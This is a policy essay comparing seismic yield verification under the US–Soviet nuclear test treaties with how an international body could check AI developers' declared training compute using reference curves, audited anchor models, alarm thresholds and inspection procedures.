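The treaty's negotiators had expected the geology to cause problems. In the original protocol, signed in 1974, both countries agreed to exchange information about the rock at their test sites and to test only there. Each country would also declare the yield, time, depth and location of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. The yields had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons, and at least 15. Seismologists could then have fitted a separate curve for each area.

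These yields would also have been self-reported, and the protocol gave neither country a way to check the other's figures, so many experts doubted their value. Suppose the Soviet Union had declared two 300-kiloton tests as 150-kiloton tests. Analysts who calibrated their curve with those figures would have halved their estimate of every other test in the area, and a 300-kiloton test would have looked legal. If AI developers all understate their training compute, the compute curve shifts in the same way.

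Without a way to check declarations, officials could also reject honest ones. In 1960, Soviet negotiators said that a 660-ton chemical explosion in Kyrgyzstan had produced as strong a seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would have. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected this because the Soviets had provided no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the claim understandable now that the difference between the regions is known.

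The two countries were to exchange the calibration data only when they ratified the treaty. The US Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The data that might have reduced those doubts therefore remained unavailable.

### Measuring explosions together

The two countries resolved this with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August and September 1988, each observed a nuclear explosion at the other's test site and measured its yield there.

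They used the hydrodynamic method, which works because a larger explosion produces a faster-expanding shock wave. In the American version, called CORRTEX, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable and shortens its working length, and instruments at the surface record how quickly this happens. For a yield near 150 kilotons, a one-metre mistake in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The American government claimed an accuracy within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris is accurate to about 10%, but it could have revealed secrets of the weapon's design.

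The Soviet explosion on 14 September tested the seismic estimates that American scientists had been using. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) estimated its yield at 113 kilotons using curves from before the experiment, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. Without a correction, the Nevada P-wave curve would have given about 360 kilotons for a 113-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk.

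*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the test's yield at 118 kilotons from recordings at four stations within 750 kilometres. It used a Nevada curve, but one for Lg waves, which travel near the surface and avoid most of the hot rock. The bias barely affects measurements of these waves, so using them was an alternative to correcting for it.

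One explosion could not calibrate the whole country because the bias varied by location. Ringdal (1989) found a difference even between the northeastern and southwestern parts of one testing area at Semipalatinsk. One yield also cannot determine both the height and the slope of a curve, so analysts still needed other data for tests of different sizes.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of the experiments led to ratification, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Its new protocol gave each country a standing right to measure the other's larger tests. If a test's planned yield was above 50 kilotons, the other country could make hydrodynamic measurements at the site and record the explosion at designated seismic stations. Above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site to check the data it had received on test conditions.

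The protocol also provided calibration points if a country conducted few large tests. If a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other country could measure two of its largest tests that year. The same rule applied to the first five years of a new test site. If the layout of a large test was unusual, the other country could demand a "reference test" with a standard layout. It would measure the yield of the reference test on site and compare both tests using its own remote monitoring.

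These rights still depended on the planned yield that the testing country announced, so each side had to keep up its own monitoring to detect large tests that the other had announced as small.

### How far the precedent applies to training compute

A test site's bias has the same effect on the yield curve as a developer's efficiency has on the compute curve. A magnitude of 6.08 at Semipalatinsk could come from 150 kilotons in cold rock or 467 kilotons in rock like Nevada's, just as a company's high scores can come from good methods or understated compute. An independent measurement can separate the two explanations. Suppose a company's models usually have a compute factor of 12, but inspectors witness one training run and find a factor of 6. If that run was typical, efficiency would explain a factor of 6 in the other models and leave a factor of 2 unexplained. Focusing inspections on the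 largest planned runs, as the 1990 protocol did with nuclear tests, would stop a developer from offering only small runs.

Calibration would achieve less for compute because individual models vary much more than explosions do. At a well-calibrated test site, the remaining uncertainty was a factor of about 1.3. In the 809-model study, the corresponding factor was about 18, even after the researchers accounted for each model's developer and release period.

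Ordinary industrial explosions may be a better comparison for training runs than nuclear tests. Khalturin and colleagues found that no straight line described their magnitudes well, even within one mining region, because blasting methods differ. Mining companies often fire many small charges in sequence, which makes the signal 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than that of a well-placed single charge. An analyst who used the researchers' slope of 0.73 and treated such a blast as a single charge would underestimate its size by a factor of about 110 to 550. The yield curve worked for nuclear tests partly because countries conducted them in similar ways.

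The rock beneath a test site also changes little over decades, so the 1988 measurements helped analysts assess old tests as well as new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions the argument that the Soviet Union would never have agreed to a calibration that could expose past violations. A developer's agreement to a witnessed run would be weaker evidence of past honesty, because training methods change. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a curve calibrated with one run would be off by a factor of six a year later.

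Nuclear testing has only a loose parallel to distillation. An explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which changes the surface waves and distorts the yield estimate. Seismologists can recognise this release by the distinctive type of wave it produces and correct for it, but a benchmark score has no separate component that shows how much of a model's ability came from a teacher.

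*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, recommends that countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of seismic experts did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but its work took two decades. Daley argues that an AI counterpart would need to work in short cycles and revise its methods as the technology changes.

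## How a treaty body could build its own reference curve

A treaty body could stop relying on developers' declarations by fitting its reference curve only to anchors, which are models whose training compute it has measured or audited itself. Seismologists got a few such data points from the joint measurements of 1988, but a few would not be enough for AI. Training compute varies over many orders of magnitude and methods keep improving, so the body would need anchors of many sizes and would have to replace them regularly.

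No such body exists, but several treaty proposals include work that one could do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and negotiating the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

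MIRI has published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor these runs, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The technical body could also test the monitored models to learn how capable a model each amount of compute can produce. Scher and colleagues want these tests to show whether the thresholds need changing, but the results would also be the data points of a reference curve. Using that curve to check declarations is an inference from their draft. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

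### Four kinds of anchor

The most independent anchors would be models that the body trains itself, on chips whose meters it controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable facility, a small "trusted cluster" that rival states can physically secure together. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard jointly. Both proposals are for checking developers' work, and training reference models would be an additional use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order", because every party must trust it not to leak secrets. That is less of a problem for reference models, which the body can train with public data and published methods.

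The body could also use models from groups that publish their weights, training data, code and logs. Examples are OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, the Marin project, the Swiss Apertus models, and open-sci-ref, a set of small reference models from the non-profit LAION. The body wouldn't have to pay for the original training, and it could check the published compute figures by rerunning some of the training steps. Rival governments could run the same checks, so they wouldn't have to trust the body or each other. But these groups may not know the methods that leading companies keep secret.

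The body could learn how well those secret methods work by watching a developer use them on small models. Developers already train small models to choose the settings for a large one. Erben and colleagues say these scaling experiments take place two to six weeks before the main run. Inspectors could choose the sizes of the small models, count the operations used to train them, and test the trained models. They could then extend the line through those scores to the large model's declared compute and see whether the large model's score fits.

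The closest published idea is the "prediction evaluation", which Erben and colleagues cite as a way to find out whether providers understand how a model will behave before they fully train it. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes how a regulator could run one. The developer submits test results for a model, and the regulator prepares a wider set of tests. The regulator describes these tests to the developer, who has to predict which ones the model will pass without being able to run them. Chan suggests, as a possible standard, that the developer should predict better than people who know little more than the model's size and training compute. A reference curve makes predictions from the same kind of basic information.

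Chan predicts one set of results from another set for the same model. Predicting a large model's score from the observed scores of small models goes beyond this, though Chan mentions scaling laws, which relate performance to size and compute, as one method developers might use.

The last kind of anchor is a frontier run that inspectors have audited using the developer's records and replayed training steps. These anchors are the most relevant to other frontier models and the hardest to get. The MIRI draft would supply audited runs, but only up to its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a monitored run, the developer would have to give inspectors an estimate of the run's FLOP and access to its training code and data. During and after the run, the developer would have to hand over saved versions of the model on request.

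| Anchor | Independence | Cost to the body | Relevance to frontier models | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the body trains | Highest | Low for small models, very high for large ones | Low if its methods are outdated | Inferred from proposals for trusted data centres |
| Fully open models | High after replay | Very low | Moderate | Inferred from existing open projects |
| Small models trained under observation | High for the small models | Low | High, if the large model uses the same methods | Inferred from prediction evaluations |
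| Audited frontier runs | Depends on the audit | Moderate, because the developer pays for training | Highest | Monitored runs are proposed, but their use in a curve is inferred |

### What the body's own models would cost

Scher and colleagues give the peak speed of an H100 chip as 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs this many operations in an hour:

9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.42×10¹⁸ FLOP

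The table uses a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 700 | $1,100–2,100 |
| 10²² | 7,000 | $11,000–21,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $1.1–2.1 million |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | $105–210 million |

Training ten anchor models spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.9×10²⁴ FLOP in total and cost $2 million to $4 million. The largest model would use more than half of that compute. A cluster of about 600 H100s could train all ten in three months.

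The total cost would be higher because the body would also have to pay staff, prepare data and search for good training settings. IBM's search for Granite 3 8B's settings cost as much as the final run. If the body skipped this work, its models would be worse than their compute allows, and other developers' models would look suspiciously good by comparison. Even if the total were ten times the cost of the final runs, the series would cost $20 million to $40 million.

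To train an anchor at 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, the body would need about 32,000 H100s. These would cost about $1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16 chips. The body would also be creating a frontier model, which the agreement in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. For anchors of this size, it would realistically have to use audited runs that developers had already paid for.

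### Extending the curve to larger models

If the body's largest anchor took 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to extend the curve a hundredfold to check a model at 10²⁶. The error of such a prediction is:

prediction error = residual scatter × √(1 + leverage)

The 1 stands for the tested model's own scatter around the curve. Leverage depends on the number of anchors and on how far the tested model is from their average. The ten anchors average 10^22.5 FLOP, 3.5 orders of magnitude below 10²⁶, and their squared distances from this average add up to 9.17. The leverage at 10²⁶ is therefore 1/10 + 3.5²/9.17, or 1.44, and the prediction error is 1.56 times the residual scatter.

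Adding two audited runs at 10²⁶ reduces the error to 1.17 times the scatter. The table shows where the body would have to set a two-standard-deviation alarm if models scatter as widely as in the 809-model study. If the curve were known perfectly, the alarm would be at a compute factor of 18.

| Anchors | Alarm at 10²⁴ FLOP | Alarm at 10²⁵ FLOP | Alarm at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | 29 | 48 | 93 |
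| The same ten and two audited runs at 10²⁶ | 21 | 24 | 30 |

With the small anchors alone, a developer at the frontier could understate its compute 50-fold and would probably escape notice.

The body could also reduce this error by training more small models. With a hundred anchors from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ instead of ten, the prediction error at 10²⁶ would be only 1.08 times the scatter, and the chips would cost $16 million to $31 million. By the formula, this is better than two audits, but the formula assumes that the curve stays straight above 10²⁴, which the body can't check by training more small models.

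The slope may be lower at high compute. In the 809-model study, it was 1.10 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute for the smaller half of major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. Suppose the slope changes from 1.10 to 0.47 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP declares 10²⁵. Its model scores 0.94 log-odds higher than a typical model at 10²⁴. A curve extended at the earlier slope predicts a gain of 1.10 at the declared 10²⁵, so the model seems slightly weak and the comparison doesn't reveal the tenfold understatement. Two audited runs at 10²⁶ would probably reveal the problem, because typical models there would fall 1.26 log-odds below the extended curve.

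If a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP can only guess on a hard test, its score provides no information about the curve. The body would need easy questions for its small anchor models and hard ones for frontier models. It would also need to test enough models on both to put the results on a common scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

### Why the body needs to know current methods

If the body trained all its anchors the same way, they would probably lie very close to a line. The curve would look precise but would only describe what the body's own methods can achieve. A company with better methods would score above the curve without having hidden anything.

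The next table shows how often this would trigger a false alarm if the body's methods were a given time behind those of the companies it inspects, the curve were otherwise perfect, and the alarm were set at 18. The threefold rate is the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the sixfold rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

| How far the body is behind | Honest models flagged, 3-fold yearly gain | Honest models flagged, 6-fold yearly gain |
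|---|---|---|
| Not behind | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 5% | 8% |
| 1 year | 11% | 22% |
| 2 years | 31% | 68% |

The body would flag the most efficient honest developers first. It could raise its curve to match the leading companies' average performance, but if it calculated that average from declared compute, it would be relying on the developers' word again.

The body could estimate how much of a large model's compute factor comes from the company's methods by observing the company train small models. Suppose the large model has a compute factor of 20 on the body's curve. If the observed small models have a factor of 15, the company's methods explain nearly all of the excess, leaving a factor of only 1.3. If the small models have a factor of 3, the remaining factor is almost 7. Some methods help large models more than small ones, so even this remainder would not prove that the company had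 hidden compute.

Developers could try to manipulate the observed runs. A company that hides its best methods during the observation only harms itself, because its large model will then look suspicious. But a company planning to understate its compute wants its small models to perform as well as possible, so that the line extended from them is high enough to explain the large model's score. It could, for example, train the small models on text generated by a strong model. Inspectors would therefore have to see the training data and check that the large run used the same methods.

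The body could also ask the developer for a written forecast of the large model's score before training starts. A company that intended to hide nine tenths of its compute would have to explain why a small declared run should produce such a good model. Chan points out that if regulators punish developers for underestimating capability, developers will overestimate it, and suggests judging the reasoning behind the forecast as well as the predicted score.

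The MIRI draft would reduce this problem. It would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list and restrict research into more efficient training, so the body would know which methods to use for its own anchors. A model that over-performed because of a secret new method would also be a legitimate concern, since the method might break the agreement.

### Fitting the curve

The main rule is to keep the models that determine the curve separate from the models that the body checks against it. The procedure could work as follows:

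1. The body publishes one counting rule for anchors and declarations. Scher and colleagues would convert all operations to their 16-bit equivalent or count them in the format used, whichever gives the higher total. The rule must also settle whether compute used after pre-training counts, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes is in dispute.
2. Before looking at any scores, it sorts the models. Anchors go into a calibration set, and models with only a declared figure go into a test set. Models with score-imputed compute go into neither.
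3. It gives every model the same unpublished test questions under the same conditions, with a limit on how much a reasoning model can compute while answering.
4. It fits the curve to the calibration set alone, treating each anchor's compute as a range if the audit left some uncertainty.
5. It calculates the compute factor of each model in the test set and compares it with an alarm level that it announced beforehand.
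6. It repeats the fit with new anchors on fixed dates.

This separation removes the distortion that false declarations cause in a pooled curve. If 30% of developers understated their compute tenfold, a typical violator would appear 10 times more efficient than the reference curve, instead of 5 times with a pooled curve. If all developers did so, they would all appear 10 times more efficient, whereas a pooled curve would make them all look normal. The body would still have to find out whether the whole industry was lying or had methods ten times more efficient than its own, which is another reason to observe small runs.

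To set the alarm, the body has to combine the different sources of error. In orders of magnitude of compute, the calculation for a model at 10²⁶ FLOP and the ten small anchors is:

total error = √(model scatter² + curve error² + declaration error²) = √(0.63² + 0.75² + 0.06²) = 0.98

The declaration error is 0.06 if honest figures are almost always accurate to within 30%. This error adds almost nothing to the total, so the body would gain little by demanding more precise declarations.

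The scatter of 0.63 comes from the 809-model study, which used developers' own figures. The body would eventually have to measure the scatter itself from audited models by many developers, which would take time. With ten such models, an error of one standard error in the measured scatter would move the ideal alarm level from 18 down to about 9 or up to about 36.

Which models the body audits also affects the curve. If inspectors audited only models that had triggered the alarm, those whose developers had reported compute honestly would be unusually efficient. Adding them to the calibration set would raise the curve and make it easier for later violators to avoid triggering the alarm. The body should therefore choose some models to audit at random. Robust regression could limit the effect of a faulty meter or a forged record, but it would not correct this selection bias.

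The faster methods improve, the more often the body should refit the curve. At a sixfold yearly gain, a curve is off by a factor of 1.6 after three months and 2.4 after six. Refitting on fixed dates would stop the body, or a government with influence over it, from changing the curve after seeing a particular country's result. But Erben and colleagues warn that providers can plan their development around predictable reviews of a threshold, and they tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body.

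One compromise is to keep the fixed dates but allow an emergency refit when a major new method appears. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for its compute thresholds. The head of the technical body can change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

### Who holds the secrets

The body would have to protect the developers' secrets and its own. To place an audited run on the curve, it needs only the training compute and the test score. Inspectors could work out both at the developer's site and leave the weights, data and code there. In the MIRI draft, the inspected country must supervise and log inspectors' access to its data, and inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the training facility.

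Even those two numbers are valuable, because together they show a rival how efficient the developer is. Publishing only the fitted curve would not fully solve this. If the curve had just two audited anchors at 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller anchors were public, each of the two developers could use its own result to work out the other's.

The test questions have to stay secret because a developer that has understated its compute benefits from a low score and, if it knows the questions, can train the model to get them wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to run private questions on a private model using confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips. Both sides approve the testing code, and each learns only the final result. The board cautions that this is probably not secure against every state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*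 adds that inspectors using this technology must make sure they are testing the model that the developer trained or deployed.

The MIRI draft could make the test questions hard to protect, because it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China. Read literally, that requirement covers the questions, and either government could give them to its own developers. As one remedy, each government could write half of the questions and keep them secret until the test. If a model did much worse on the half its own government wrote than on the other half, inspectors would have reason to suspect that it had been trained to fail.

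### What should happen after an alarm

The treaty body should respond to an alarm by requesting records, because most alarms would probably be false. Suppose developers declare 100 models in a year and understate the compute of two of them tenfold. With a perfectly known curve and an alarm level of 18, about two honest models would trigger an alarm, and each understated model would have only a 34% chance of triggering one. The body would get about three alarms, of which fewer than one on average would be correct. Lowering the alarm level to 5 would produce about 14 or 15 alarms, of which one or two would be correct.

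Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap between two calculations of the same run's compute as evidence of a violation. A compute factor of 10 should not be read the same way, because models with honestly reported compute differ from a reference curve by much more than two such calculations differ from each other.

Under the MIRI draft, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or require a country to give up AI hardware. As a last resort, countries may attack facilities when there is "credible evidence" of prohibited development. A high test score alone should not count as credible evidence.

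The body could begin by retesting the model on new questions, in case the first score was a fluke. If the result held, it would ask the developer for its token counts, chip-hours and training logs, and for the names of any teacher models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections of developers that would suit the next stage. Inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code. The country concerned would have to allow them in.

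The request for records would fit into a procedure already in the MIRI draft. Any member can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the country must grant access within 24 hours. Each country can receive at most 20 of these inspections a year, so the body could not use one for every unusual score.

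A challenge inspection also requires the Council's consensus. Under the draft, only the United States and China could block inspections of their own developers. The request for clarification doesn't need the Council's consent, which is a good reason to make it the automatic response to an alarm.

The flagged country needs a fair chance to contest the result. It should receive the full calculation, including which anchors the body used and how it set the alarm. It could then ask for a new test, let inspectors replay parts of the training run, or have the developer train a few small models under observation to show that the developer's methods are as good as claimed. Five days is enough to hand over existing records but may be too short for new training runs, so the body should allow more time for those. A panel that had not worked on the curve could hear the appeal.

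If the country refused to cooperate at all, the body could treat the refusal itself as a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest defining non-cooperation as a procedural violation, and note that parties under nuclear inspection may be presumed guilty of a real violation if they refuse to cooperate. The developer would then be in breach for withholding its records, whatever the test score.

### Whether audits make the curve unnecessary

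A treaty body has little need for a reference curve for a model its inspectors have fully audited, because they can measure the training compute directly. In the MIRI draft, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval before every declared run above 10²² FLOP, so the body would not need a curve to decide which of those runs to check.

Such thorough audits may not be possible for some time. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around chip-based monitoring until researchers make substantial progress on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether monitoring built into hardware can work between states. The most optimistic estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Until thorough audits are possible, a body with few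 inspectors could use the curve to help decide which records to examine first.

The curve can also point to a secret training run that an accurate audit of a declared run would miss. Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its outputs to train a small model with 5×10²³ FLOP. It declares the small model's compute truthfully, and inspectors confirm the figure. That figure doesn't include the compute used to train the secret model, but the small model may score far above the curve, which would give inspectors a reason to ask where its training data came from.

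The answer might still be innocent. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them, any of which could be the teacher. The country would find it harder to explain a student that was better than every teacher legally available to it.

The body may also find a model that nobody has declared, or one from a country outside the treaty, where it has no right to see records. Suppose the model performs like a typical one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. With the ten small anchors, the true figure could be up to 29 times lower or higher, from 3.4×10²² to 2.9×10²⁵ FLOP. The body could not tell whether the developer had exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. But the whole range is above 10²², the level at which a member country would have had to report the run, so the body would have good reason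 to look for the chips that trained the model.
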